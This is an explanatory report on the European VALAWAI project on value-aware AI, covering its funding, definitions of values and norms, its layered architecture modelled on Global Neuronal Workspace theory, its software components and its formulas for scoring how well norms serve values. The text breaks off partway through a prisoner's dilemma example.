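# VALAWAI: the European project on value-aware artificial intelligence

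## What is VALAWAI, and what did it promise?

VALAWAI, short for Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence, is a European research project that set out to build AI systems able to represent human values, act on them and explain behaviour in terms of them. Six organisations from Spain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands took part, led by the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) in Barcelona, part of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The partners planned a layered software architecture that borrows from a theory of human consciousness, and a toolbox for building applications on it. They chose social media, social robots and medical decision-making as test cases.

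### Money, partners and dates

The European Innovation Council (EIC), which backs new technology under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, financed VALAWAI through a 2021 call for proposals named "Awareness Inside". In the text of the call, *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, the EIC asked for concepts of awareness that also fit machines, a demonstration that awareness makes some technology better, and a general approach to engineering awareness.

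Eight consortia won grants with a total budget of €27 million, according to the European Innovation Council's *Awareness inside*. They disagreed on what awareness is. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from all eight projects, reports that one team set awareness in opposition to consciousness while another treated the two as near synonyms. The VALAWAI team took awareness to mean, above all, awareness of values.

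The project's EU contribution is €3,926,432, as the European Innovation Council states on its project page. Carles Sierra, the director of IIIA, is the coordinator. VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements* set out who does what:

- IIIA-CSIC manages the project, works on the medical case and develops the toolbox.
- The Hospital del Mar research institute in Barcelona works on the medical case, helps to define a model of moral cognition for AI, and runs behavioural and neuroscience studies.
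- The Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia designs experiments on how people behave with social robots.
- Ghent University also works on social robots.
- Sony Europe leads the social media case. Its tasks include detecting signs of moral values in posts, building a browser-style plug-in for users, and defining measures of value awareness.
- Studio Stelluti, in Brussels, publicises the results and looks for ways to exploit them.

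Hospital del Mar and its research institute manage nearly €950,000, close to a quarter of the grant, according to the institute's *European Support for Validating Artificial Intelligence Tools Sensitive to Human Values* (2022).

Sierra runs VALAWAI, but much of its founding argument comes from Luc Steels, whom Della Santina and colleagues list under Studio Stelluti. Steels, who has worked in AI since the early 1970s, wrote the proposal and brought the partners together, according to the interview in DeepSync's *Conscious machines?*. He also oversees communication across "the portfolio", presumably the group of eight Awareness Inside projects.

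VALAWAI began on 1 October 2022, according to researchportal.be's *Tony Belpaeme*, a Ghent roboticist's profile in a Flemish research database. The whole group of projects started that month. The European Innovation Council's list of winning proposals, *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, gives VALAWAI 48 months, which implies an end on 30 September 2026, but no public document seems to confirm that date or mention an extension. An undated European Innovation Council page, still online in July 2026, describes VALAWAI as nearing its final phase, with the large tasks of consolidating the toolbox and validating value-aware AI in real-world settings still ahead. VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* lists the project among the supporters of a research workshop in August 2026.

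No final report seems to have appeared by December 2026, which would not be strange only two months after a September finish. The latest progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, is *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, which covers October 2023 to March 2025. A CORDIS results page with the same title listed 13 public deliverables by December 2025, none of them a final report. There is therefore no official account of progress for the last eighteen months of the planned schedule, and anyone judging that period has to rely on papers and code.

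### Values, value systems and norms

A value is an abstract principle that guides behaviour. For example, three people who share a flat might value rest, hospitality and fairness. Della Santina and colleagues give other examples, such as not harming others or speaking the truth.

The meaning of a value depends on the setting. For three flatmates, fairness may mean taking turns with the washing-up. When they split the rent, it may mean equal shares or a larger share for whoever has the big room, and they can disagree about this even if they all sincerely believe in fairness. Mathematical definitions vary too. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists have formalised income inequality alone through many equations, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. Storing the label "fairness" in a system therefore does not specify what the system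 should do.

A value system is the set of values that a person or group holds, together with the relative importance of each. Two flatmates may both value rest and hospitality but disagree about which matters more. The flat can also have a value system, but somebody has to produce it. Osman names two ways to do this: aggregate the individual systems, or let the parties argue and negotiate until they settle on one.

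A norm is a rule that permits, forbids or requires actions in a group, such as "No guests after eleven on weekdays." This norm promotes rest and demotes hospitality, so whether it is a good rule for this flat depends on the value system of the people who live there. In VALAWAI's three fields, the norms are the community rules of a social network, the protocols that doctors follow in end-of-life decisions, and the constraints that designers build into a robot. The project's researchers treat norms as a group's means of serving its values, and in much of their technical work they assess how well a given norm does that.

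### Two definitions of value-aware AI

The grant text, CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, opens by defining value-aware AI as including a component that performs "the same function as human moral consciousness". Osman, a researcher at IIIA, later defined it differently, as a system that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains behaviour in terms of it.

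| | Grant text on CORDIS | Osman |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Same function as human moral consciousness | None |
| Whose values | A value system that the AI acquires and maintains, plus awareness of its users' value systems | A human's value system |
| Use in decisions | The AI decides whether actions are morally acceptable | The AI abides by the human's value system |
| Behaviour of others | The AI understands the intent and motivation of users and engages with them correctly | The AI explains it in terms of the value system |
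| The AI's own behaviour | No requirement in the definition | The AI explains it in terms of the value system |

Moral consciousness is the most visible loss. Dropping it was probably wise, since there is no agreed test for it, and even the officials who wrote the call conceded that researchers struggle to agree on what being aware means. Osman's three abilities can at least be checked. One can compare the values a system attributes to a person with those the person reports, watch whether the system keeps to those values, and ask people whether its explanations make sense.

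A less obvious loss is moral judgement. Suppose the flatmates install a household assistant. Under the grant definition, the assistant would have its own value system, distinct from theirs, and could conclude that the guest rule is wrong. Under Osman's, it would learn what the flatmates care about and keep to that. If they cared about keeping foreigners out, an assistant that served this preference faithfully and explained it clearly would still fit Osman's definition, which leaves humans to decide which values deserve to be followed.

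Osman also added explanation as one of three pillars. The grant text mentions explainable AI as a general aim but does not include explanation in its definition.

The ambitious and modest versions of the goal overlapped. The progress report covering the period to March 2025 still calls for AI that is "morally capable" and has the self-awareness to justify its behaviour in moral terms, and Osman's paper came out in the same year. The modest version seems to have become the usual one. The council's current project page describes VALAWAI as building systems that understand and follow value frameworks and use them to explain behaviour, and VALE 2026's *Call for papers* describes the research field in much the same terms.

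### How awareness differs from alignment

VALAWAI's work is related to the value-alignment problem, which researchers had named long before the project began. That problem, which Osman introduces through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is how to build systems whose behaviour accords with human values. Within VALAWAI, alignment also has a narrower technical sense, as a number that measures how far an action, a norm or a set of norms promotes or demotes a given value. The guest rule, for example, might score well for rest and badly for hospitality.

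If the flatmates fit a lock that shuts out visitors at eleven, the lock enforces the norm without fail, and the flat's behaviour is aligned with rest. But the lock has no representation of rest, cannot weigh it against the needs of a friend stranded in the rain, and cannot explain why the door will not open. The project uses "awareness" to mean these missing abilities. Della Santina and colleagues give the example of firefighters, who form a picture of a burning building (its layout, the people inside, the materials on fire), use it to choose what to do, and can afterwards explain the choice. A value-aware system would do the same with the values and norms relevant to a situation.

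The Sony team (Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) ranks alignment below awareness and awareness below consciousness in *VALAWAI*, its slides for a talk in Paris. The team adds that awareness depends on a system's design and process as well as its output. Two systems could therefore give identical answers to every question while only one was value-aware. The slides list three conditions for awareness: the system has access to the relevant information, represents it coherently, and can express that representation.

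A sceptic may ask what value-awareness adds if a system without it gives the same answers. The project's best reply is that a system with an explicit representation of values should handle new cases better and give reasons that reflect how it really decided. Both are claims about performance, and they need evidence. Explanation is a large part of what separates awareness from alignment, yet Osman writes that research on value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped". Osman hopes to build it on the group's symbolic work, in which programmers write down values and their meanings explicitly.

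Osman also applies the idea to people. A tool that shows doctors or trainee firefighters which values their actions would promote makes them more value-aware, even if one doubts that the software itself is. This is a much less demanding goal than moral consciousness, and perhaps a more useful one.

### Why not simply train on good examples?

The consortium wanted more than alignment because, as it argues in its progress report, simply aligning AI systems with curated data (examples that people have selected for the purpose) is insufficient. It also observes that users often credit AI systems with intentions and value awareness that the systems do not have, which it considers confusing and in some cases dangerous. Its alternative is to build computational models of awareness and put values into them. The project assumes that curated data is insufficient, and experiments on trained models can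 provide evidence for or against that premise.

In the DeepSync interview, Steels explains the thinking behind VALAWAI. Generative AI is "amazing", Steels says, "but it doesn't grasp meaning". It is a prediction machine that completes text or composes music without understanding what either is about. Steels wants systems that can reason about consequences, understand ethical constraints and act within a moral framework. The concern predates VALAWAI, since Steels was scientific coordinator of an earlier EU project on meaning and understanding in AI, according to VIU's *Word of the month from MUHAI*.

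Steels does not spell out how meaning connects to values, but the link is easy to reconstruct. If "fairness" means one thing for the washing-up and another for the rent, a system that handles only the word, and not what it is about, will eventually misapply it. The weak point is that Steels offers no test in the interview for whether a system can "grasp meaning". A language model will readily justify a decision by appeal to fairness when a user asks, so the claim has to concern the process behind the words, which is also where Prevedello and colleagues locate awareness.

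### The five objectives

The consortium set itself five objectives, which CORDIS gives in the progress report:

1. Construct and implement a computational model of value awareness, the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace (RGNW). It extends the Global Neuronal Workspace, a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information across its specialised processors, with a layer that reflects on values.
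2. Develop a framework for analysing situations and making decisions in a value-aware way.
3. Demonstrate that the RGNW works adequately in social media, social robots and medical decision-making.
4. Show how value-aware AI can reduce the negative side effects of existing AI technologies.
5. Prototype, engineer and release a toolbox for value-aware AI.

The published summary sets no numerical target for any of the five objectives, so judging them takes some interpretation, and each calls for different evidence. Working code and documentation could satisfy the objectives on the model and the toolbox. The framework for decisions needs a method precise enough for others to apply. The demonstration in three fields must use the architecture itself, so a good stand-alone program for hospitals would not count for much if it did not use the RGNW. Reducing side effects is the hardest to show, because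 it requires evidence of less polarisation, manipulation or harm with the system than without it. The funder had asked only for a proof of principle or a laboratory-validated prototype, not a finished product.

According to the progress report, by March 2025, two and a half years into the project, the three use cases were at the stage of initial data collection and focus groups, and the experiments on negative effects were still in preparation. The report gives no results on the reduction of harm. Parts of the text may be older than the period it covers, since it refers to results from "the first year", and the list of deliverables from December 2025 already includes two versions of the toolbox and an online observatory of moral language in social media.

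## How does the layered architecture work, and what software implements it?

VALAWAI splits an AI system into small programs, called components, and sorts them into three layers. C0 components sense and act, C1 components make decisions, and C2 components reflect on values. They exchange messages through a central program, the Master of VALAWAI (MOV). The team modelled this arrangement on the Global Neuronal Workspace (GNW) theory, but its documented software implements only part of the theory.

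### The theory of consciousness

Most of what the brain does is unconscious. Its specialised processors recognise faces, parse sentences and keep the body upright, largely independently of one another. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that people become conscious of a piece of information, and can talk about it, remember it and act on it, when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processors at once. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and a colleague proposed that neurons with long-range connections select the information and broadcast it. These neurons are spread across the brain but are especially dense in regions such as the prefrontal cortex.

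When someone is absorbed in a novel and a phone buzzes next door, the story and the buzz compete for the workspace, which has room for very little at a time. If the buzz wins, the workspace neurons that code for it suddenly fire together while the rest fall silent. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, call this "ignition". The reader then knows that the phone is buzzing and can decide whether to get up. If the buzz loses, the hearing regions of the brain still process it, but the activity dies away and the reader never notices.

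A good deal of evidence supports ignition, the all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. In the experiments that Mashour and colleagues review, the first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can look the same whether or not a person consciously perceives a stimulus, but the two cases then diverge sharply. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that when a stimulus is at the threshold of perception, the same image or sound can produce a strong response on one trial and almost none on the next.

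### Adding a layer for values

Baars based the theory partly on "blackboard systems", AI systems from the late 1960s in which separate programs write their findings on a shared data structure and read what the others have written. VALAWAI's *Neural Models*, the part of the project's documentation that covers the theory, maps the specialised modules to C0 and the workspace to C1. The team assumes a "winner-takes-all" dynamic, in which the outputs of different modules compete until the system reaches one coherent hypothesis about the state of the world and what to do.

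The team then adds C2, a layer that monitors C1, deliberates, and feeds its conclusions back. The result is the RGNW, the model named in the project's first objective. The main argument for C2 comes from moral psychology, where researchers such as Jonathan Haidt distinguish quick intuitions from slower, explicit reasoning. C0 and C1 are supposed to supply the intuitions, and C2 the reasoning.

The labels C1 and C2 come from the consciousness literature, where Dehaene and Naccache use them for two abilities of a single system. C1 is the ability to make a piece of information available for any purpose, and C2 is the ability to monitor oneself, which includes noticing errors and knowing what one does not know. VALAWAI turns these abilities into layers of separate programs and narrows C2 to values. A program could therefore score a medical treatment for justice without the self-monitoring needed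 to judge how reliable that score is.

The theory also does not require values to be in the top layer. In Baars's version, as Mashour and colleagues describe it, value systems are among the processors that share the workspace, alongside memory and plans for movement. VALAWAI's own list of bottom-layer modules includes "value judgment". Giving values their own layer is therefore a design decision, with the practical advantage that developers can inspect or replace the part that deals with values without changing the rest.

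### What each layer does

If the flatmates' household assistant ran on this architecture, the door camera and lock would be C0 components. A C1 component would decide whether to open the door, following the rule against guests after eleven. A C2 component would assess how well that rule, or a particular refusal to open the door, serves rest and hospitality.

According to VALAWAI's architecture guide, parameters (such as a camera's sensitivity to movement) govern C0 components, norms govern C1 components, and values govern C2 components.

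The guide gives face recognition, sentiment analysis and emotion recognition as examples of C0 work. Many such modules are already available on AI on Demand, a European platform for sharing AI software, and the team planned to write new ones only when necessary. The team expected C1 components to be harder to reuse, because decisions depend heavily on the setting. It considers C2 the main innovation. This layer needs ways to acquire and represent values, measure alignment with them, and explain behaviour in terms of them.

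A C2 component can influence the rest of the system directly, by changing other components or the connections between them, or indirectly, by sending a C1 component feedback about values and leaving the decision to that component. In the flat, the direct route might replace the camera's software, while the indirect one would send the door program feedback that turning away a friend in the rain scores badly for hospitality. The indirect route only works if the C1 component's developers have programmed it to use such feedback.

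### Data flow and control flow

The architecture distinguishes between sending information and changing how something behaves. When a C0 component informs a C1 component that a post contains hate speech, that is data flow. Control flow comes in three kinds, which the guide also illustrates with hate speech:

- Control over components. A C1 component updates the parameters of a hate-speech detector to make it more accurate.
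- Control over connections, or the "topology". A C2 component switches a C1 decision-maker from one hate-speech detector to another that incorporates feedback from users.
- Control over the world. A C0 component suspends a user from an online community.

The switch between detectors is the most distinctive of these. Suppose the members of a support group often use a word among themselves that outsiders use as an insult. The standard detector flags their posts, and the moderation program, which follows the rule "remove hate speech", takes them down. A C2 component designed to promote fairness could detect the pattern and connect the moderation program to a detector trained on the group's complaints, so that the program applies the same rule to different evidence.

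Components can control only those in lower layers: C2 components can control C1 and C0 components, and C1 components can control C0 components. Only C0 components interact with the outside world. A component also needs a representation of whatever it controls. To retune a detector, for example, it needs a representation of the detector's parameters. The guide also says that communication with C2 components should always stay open, which is a sensible precaution because the system could otherwise cut off its own value checks.

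### How the software works

The MOV turns this scheme into running code. The project's Java tutorial, by VALAWAI, uses a C1 component that controls the temperature of a room. Together with the VALAWAI description of the MOV, it shows what happens when a component joins:

1. The controller starts up and sends the MOV its layer, name and version, along with a file that describes every message it can send or receive.
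2. The MOV checks the registration and stores it in a database.
3. The MOV compares message formats. If a thermometer component publishes a number and a unit in the format that the controller expects, the MOV creates a connection between them. It also looks for components that can receive the controller's instructions for heating and ventilation.
4. The MOV confirms the registration and sends the controller an identifier.
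5. The thermometer publishes a reading. The MOV, which listens to all the channels on which components publish, looks up the connections and forwards the reading to the controller. RabbitMQ, a widely used open-source message broker, carries the messages.
6. If a C2 component has declared that it can receive messages of this kind, the MOV sends it a copy.
7. When the controller shuts down, it notifies the MOV, which removes its connections.

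The thermometer and the controller can each be built without knowledge of the other, so different teams can write them in different programming languages and run them on different machines. This suits a consortium in which a hospital, a robotics laboratory and Sony all contribute parts.

VALAWAI's *Component Specification* requires developers to supply a description, a licence, a record of changes, a file for deploying the component, and the file of message formats, which follows the public standard AsyncAPI. Each channel's name includes the word "data" or "control". In the specification's example, a speech-to-text component receives recordings on a "data" channel and new settings, such as a default language, on a "control" channel. The documented procedure for making connections treats both kinds of channel alike and does not seem to check that control messages go from higher layers to lower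 ones, so this part of the architecture may depend on developers following the rules.

The format check compares only the structure of messages, so it can't detect when two components define a value differently. For example, one component might count equal rents as fair while another adjusts for room size. If both use a number labelled "fairness", the formats match and the MOV will connect them. The developers have to make sure that the two definitions agree.

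### What a C2 component can see and change

C2 components have a special channel for monitoring other components. VALAWAI's *Notify about a sent message through a topology connection* says that the channel carries the content of each message, its sender and receiver, the connection between them and the time. A C2 component is notified only of messages in formats that its developer has declared, so it will miss any type of message that the developer did not anticipate.

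The mechanism for the project's most distinctive kind of control is simple, at least on paper. According to VALAWAI's *Modify topology connection*, the C2 component sends the MOV a short message with a connection's identifier and an instruction to enable, disable or remove it. To switch hate-speech detectors, the component would disable the connection from the old detector and enable the one from the new detector. If it does not know the identifiers, it can ask the MOV for a list of connections.

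A C2 component receives its copy of a message when the original goes out, and the documentation describes no way for it to hold the original back. It may therefore be unable to stop a bad decision it has just noticed, though it can prevent the next one. That may be fine for moderating posts, where a moderator can restore what a program has removed, but it is a poor fit for a robot arm or a drug order. Developers who want a veto would have to make the C1 or C0 component wait for approval before acting.

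The message that changes a connection also has no field for a reason. A C2 component can therefore change the system's connections without recording which value prompted the change, even though explaining behaviour in terms of values is one of the project's central aims. A developer could put the reason in the MOV's central log, which accepts free text, but the format does not require it.

The sample C2 component in VALAWAI's Python tutorial receives a copy of each message and prints its contents. Where it would decide whether to disable a connection, the code has a comment with a placeholder named "some_condition". One should not expect much more from a tutorial, but the placeholder stands in for the research problem, which is working out from a stream of messages that a connection is harming a value. Once that is known, sending the command to disable the connection is easy.

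### The twenty components

In April 2026 the documentation listed seven C0, four C1 and nine C2 components, in VALAWAI's *C0*, VALAWAI's *C1* and VALAWAI's *C2*. No later additions seem to be public. Grouping them by purpose gives a clearer picture than the layers do:

| Purpose | C0 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions | Patient Treatment UI | NIT Protocol Manager | Treatment valuators for autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence |
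| Social media | Text Preprocessing, Topic Detection Model | Moral-Topic Similarity | MFT Values Detection |
| Social robots and dialogue | Furhat Interface, Text Interface | LLM Dialogue Manager | LLM Reflection |
| Email | Email Sensor, Email Actuator | LLM Email Replier | None |
| Analysis of norms and values | None | None | Alignment Calculator, Shapley Calculator, Value Compatibility Calculator |

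Fourteen of the twenty components each serve one of the project's three test cases. The medical components take a doctor's proposed treatment, check it against the hospital's protocol for Therapeutic Intensity Levels (NIT), and score it on four bioethical principles. The protocol fixes the interventions allowed for a patient near the end of life. The social media components process Twitter posts, and the one in C2 identifies moral concerns in posts about immigration. The robot components let a person talk or type to a social robot, and a C2 component comments on the dialogue based on a list of values.

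The three calculators are the most general components. They measure how well a set of norms serves a value, how much each norm contributes, and how compatible several values are. LLM Reflection also looks fairly reusable, because the list of values is an input. The email components read a message, draft a reply and send it. They could be useful in many applications, but on their own they have nothing to do with values.

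The list contains no hate-speech detectors, although the architecture guide explains control over connections with an example of switching between two. The toolbox also lacks face recognition, sentiment analysis and emotion recognition, which the guide gives as examples of C0 work. A developer could add these, perhaps from AI on Demand, but the toolbox does not yet offer the broad range of ready-made C0 components that the guide suggests.

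It is also debatable whether everything in C2 is reflection. Identifying the moral concerns in a tweet is classification, much like identifying its sentiment, which the guide places in C0. The component that does this deals with values but does not examine the system's own behaviour. The treatment valuators are closer to C2's stated purpose because they assess a proposed action. None of the nine short descriptions mentions changing another component or a connection. As described, these components calculate, detect or comment, so they fit the indirect route, in which C2 supplies information and something or someone else acts on it.

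### Does the software contain a workspace?

The MOV most closely resembles the theory in how it broadcasts. It can forward one message to many components, and new components can join without changes to existing ones. However, a message reaches only the components that have declared a matching format, whereas in the theory whatever enters the workspace becomes available to processors across the brain.

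Messages in the MOV don't seem to compete with each other. If two hate-speech detectors classify a post differently, the MOV forwards both results. The documentation describes no procedure for scoring rival messages, picking a winner or suppressing the loser. The MOV also has no limited space that messages must compete for, and no threshold at which one message suddenly takes over the system, so nothing in it corresponds to ignition.

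The developers knew that something would have to do this job. *Neural Models* suggests either a central supervisor that handles contradictory information and decides which hypotheses get more attention, or a self-organising system. The architecture guide defers the choice between a centralised and a distributed approach as an implementation detail. The MOV is central, and the documentation calls it a "decision-maker", but it decides where messages go, not what is true or what to do.

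None of the four C1 components is described as gathering rival hypotheses, selecting one and publishing it to all components. A developer could write one that does, but could do the same with any message broker.

The ability to rewire the system is closer to the theory. According to Mashour and colleagues, workspace neurons can "selectively mobilize or suppress" particular processors through top-down connections. A C2 component does something similar, though much more crudely, when it disables a connection.

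The missing workspace creates a practical problem, even though a value-aware system might not need ignition. In the RGNW, competition in C1 produces a single coherent picture of the situation for C2 to reflect on, whereas in the software C2 receives copies of separate messages. One message may contain the information that it is past eleven, another that someone is at the door, and a third that it is raining. The moral question about the stranded friend arises only when these are put together. If no C1 component does that, the developer of the C2 component has to make it understand the situation before it can reflect on values.

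The documented software is therefore best described as a message broker with a useful addition, a channel through which some components can watch and rewire the others. "Reflective" is a reasonable word for this channel, but the rest of the software does too little to justify the name "Global Neuronal Workspace". According to CORDIS, the project originally planned to base its toolbox on "an architecture for consciousness", and the code falls well short of that.

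Researchers have found something more like a workspace in a language model that nobody designed to have one. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds a small set of concepts in a form that it can report and use for many kinds of reasoning. When the company's researchers replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", the model misidentified the language of a Spanish text and named the franc, not the peseta, as the country's old currency. But it still wrote fluent Spanish, which suggests that routine processing happens elsewhere. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the GNW, consider this a close functional parallel to their theory. They also note differences, such as the lack of the brain's self-sustaining activity, and think that ignition has not yet been fully demonstrated in the model.

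This finding casts doubt on VALAWAI's assumption that engineers would have to build the workspace explicitly. Three of the twenty components use large language models. If the finding holds for those models, each of these components already contains a workspace, but the MOV and the C2 layer cannot observe it because they have access only to the messages the component sends.

### A second implementation for robots

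The documentation presents a second way to implement the architecture, using the Robot Operating System (ROS 2), a popular open-source framework for building robots. According to VALAWAI's overview, *Implementations*, the documentation will explain how ROS 2 handles communication and control between the layers, and will showcase value-aware robots.

VALAWAI's *Robot Operating System (ROS2)* goes through the MOV's functions one by one and argues that ROS 2 can do the same or better. For example, components can discover one another without a central hub, and ROS 2 removes them automatically when they shut down. The document concludes that ROS 2 could replace the MOV in complex robotic applications, but it names no released software package and gives no example of a C2 component running on ROS 2.

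The comparison is plausible for ordinary communication, which is the purpose of ROS 2, but weaker for reflection. As an equivalent to the MOV's notifications, the developers cite command-line tools that let a programmer inspect messages. A value-aware robot would need C2 components that receive those messages automatically and respond to them. ROS 2 may well allow this, but the developers have so far argued for it without demonstrating it.

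### One hub, and values chosen by hand

The developers admit that the MOV is a single point of failure. Every message passes through it, so if it stops, the components can no longer communicate. RabbitMQ lets the components run on many machines, but they still depend on the MOV to coordinate them.

For a safety layer, a partial failure can be worse than a total stop. If the MOV goes down, every component stops receiving data, including the C1 decision-makers. If only a C2 component crashes, the connections between C0 and C1 appear to stay in place, so the system may keep making decisions without any check against values. The documentation describes no rule that C1 must pause until C2 returns, though a hospital or a robot maker would probably want one.

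A central hub also concentrates the security risk, since whoever controls it can rewire the system. VALAWAI's *Deployment* warns users to immediately change the default password, which is "password". Such a default is normal for research software like the MOV, which is not a finished product.

According to the architecture guide, C2 components govern the others and are themselves governed by values, which people currently select by hand before the system runs. Letting users influence these values directly is a possibility for future work. None of the nine C2 components seems to learn a person's value system, although the guide lists acquiring values among the abilities that C2 needs, and Osman's definition of value-aware AI begins with identifying a human's values.

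Setting values by hand lets people inspect the choice in advance and prevents the system from replacing its values with worse ones. A fixed list may be exactly right for a hospital that already has agreed principles, but it suits the flatmates less well. If one moves out and a night-shift nurse moves in, the assistant will keep applying the old balance between rest and hospitality until someone changes the settings.

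In the conference talk *Machines that now what matters*, Sierra (2025) argues that humans should control AI as communities, not as isolated individuals. But Sierra also says that the human designer decides how to translate a value into concrete goals, and so controls what the value means. These positions are compatible only if the designer answers to the community. The software has no mechanism for that, such as a vote or a negotiation, so it has to happen outside the system.

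### Who else uses it?

Anyone can try the toolbox, because the source code of all its components is public on GitHub, mostly under version 3 of the GNU General Public License. The licence lets anyone use and modify the code, but requires those who distribute a modified version to publish its source on the same terms, which may put off some companies. The MOV has had several releases, since the deployment instructions give 1.4.0 as a sample version number. These releases indicate that the team has maintained the software, but they don't show whether anyone else has adopted it.

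A developer who only wants to calculate alignment may not need the architecture. Nieves Montes of IIIA has published a Python package for this and describes it in *ValAlgn*. One of its two modules runs simulations to estimate how well a set of norms serves a value, and can search for better norms. The other takes norms written in a specialised language, turns them into a game-theory model, and analyses how rational players would behave.

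CORDIS also lists ValueAlignment, a library for calculating value alignment, as registered intellectual property. The applicant is the Spanish National Research Council, and the date is 12 December 2024. The library's name and purpose suggest that it is closely related to Montes's package, though the entry does not confirm this. Registration is not evidence that anyone outside the project uses the library.

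Outside adoption of the toolbox seems to be small, or at least poorly documented. This is common for research software, but other people need to use a general-purpose toolbox before anyone can tell how general it is. The best evidence of adoption should come from the two public releases, since the CORDIS list describes each as software plus a report on its release "as well as its adoption". But the published summaries give no user numbers and name no outside organisation that has built an application. In the progress report to March 2025 on CORDIS, the consortium writes only that the architecture "could" serve third parties. In 2026 the European Innovation Council still listed growing the community around value engineering among the project's next steps.

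## How can a program calculate whether a rule serves a value?

A program can calculate whether a rule serves a value once somebody has written an equation for what counts as serving it. The program runs an ordinary computer simulation of what would happen under the rule and uses the equation to score the outcome. Writing the equation takes moral judgement, and most of the difficulties with VALAWAI's mathematics come from this step.

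### From a label to a measurement

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent fairness as a taxonomy rather than just a label. The taxonomy is a diagram that branches from abstract ideas to concrete ones. "Fairness" is at the top, narrower ideas such as "balanced give and take" are below it, and the bottom level contains properties that a program can check, such as whether someone asks for help no more often than they offer it.

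Formally, a taxonomy consists of nodes, arrows and an importance function:

- Each node is either a label or a measurable property. Properties can appear only at the ends of branches, as leaves.
- Each arrow leads from a general idea to a more specific one. A node can have several parents ("equal treatment" belongs under both "equality" and "social justice"), but the arrows can never form a loop.
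- The importance function gives a node a number or leaves it undefined. In the examples the numbers run from −1, for something a person opposes, to 1.

Importance also has to be coherent, which means that a parent's importance must be some kind of average of its children's. This follows from requiring that the order of the children doesn't matter, that a parent whose children all have the same importance has that importance too, and that raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple mean.

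To score behaviour, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, and averages the products:

Alignment = sum of (importance × satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

Suppose three flatmates divide "fairness" into "sharing chores", which has two properties, and "fair rent", which has one. They set how important each property is, and the program measures satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

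| Property | Importance | Satisfaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone washes up equally often | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Everyone shops equally often | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Rent matches room size | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

"Sharing chores" gets an importance of 0.6, the mean of 0.8 and 0.4. "Fair rent" has only one property, so it gets that property's importance of 1.0. The importance of fairness is the mean of 0.6 and 1.0, which is 0.8. The flat's alignment with fairness is (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.2, a weakly positive score. The chores raise it, and the rent lowers it because someone is paying too much for a small room.

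The labels higher up are there so that people can discuss and revise what they mean by fairness. The alignment score does not depend on them.

Osman and d'Inverno call their formula a weighted average, but it divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, so adding a perfectly satisfied property can lower the score. For example, if the flatmates add a fourth property, equal shelf space in the fridge, with an importance of 0.1, and satisfy it perfectly, their score falls from 0.2 to 0.175. If the formula divided by total importance, the score would rise from 0.27 to 0.30. Without this easy fix, one should not compare scores from taxonomies with different numbers of leaves.

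The paper's running example is uHelp, an app developed at IIIA that people use to find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who ask for help and never offer it. That definition did not suit a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy can include both meanings, and each community gives zero importance to the properties it does not need.

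The example also shows how easily an equation can go wrong. The text defines fairness as not asking for more help than one offers, but the printed equation has the ratio upside down. It requires requests divided by offers to be greater than 1 and gives higher scores to higher ratios, so someone who asked for help ten times and offered it twice would score very well. This is almost certainly a mistake, but nothing in the taxonomy would catch it. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people affected to agree on the abstract ideas while engineers write the properties, so the people best placed to notice the mistake might never see the equation.

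VALAWAI funded this work together with two Spanish projects, and Hospital del Mar is using the approach to model the four bioethical principles.

### Scoring a norm by where it leads

To score a norm, a program also has to work out what would happen if people lived under it. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) describes the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A norm changes where the actions lead. For example, without taxes, being paid takes a worker from a state with savings of x to one with savings of x plus the salary. Under a norm that imposes a 20% income tax, the same action leads to savings of x plus 80% of the salary.

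A value, in this model, is a preference between states. For a given person and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the person prefers state s′ to state s. The alignment of norm n with value v is the average preference over all the steps that the world could take under the norm:

Algn(n, v) = sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path ÷ total number of steps

There are usually too many paths to list, so the program samples some at random and cuts them off at a fixed length. Suppose it simulates two paths of two steps each under the flatmates' rule against late guests. On one path, the steps score 0.5 and 0.3 for rest. On the other, they score 0.4 and −0.2, with the negative score arising because the flatmates start playing loud music when their guests have gone. The four scores add up to 1.0, so the rule's alignment with rest is their average, 0.25.

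Sierra and colleagues tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a progressive tax (3 points on a gain of 6, 5 points on a gain of 9, nothing on smaller gains) and a flat tax of one third.

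The researchers also wrote four equations for what "equality" might mean to a player. Under the strictest, a state is better if the players' totals are closer together. Two moderate versions combine equality with the player's own gain. The last counts only the player's own gain, so it hardly describes equality, but it is a useful comparison. The program then sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, with each player choosing at random from the moves the researchers allowed.

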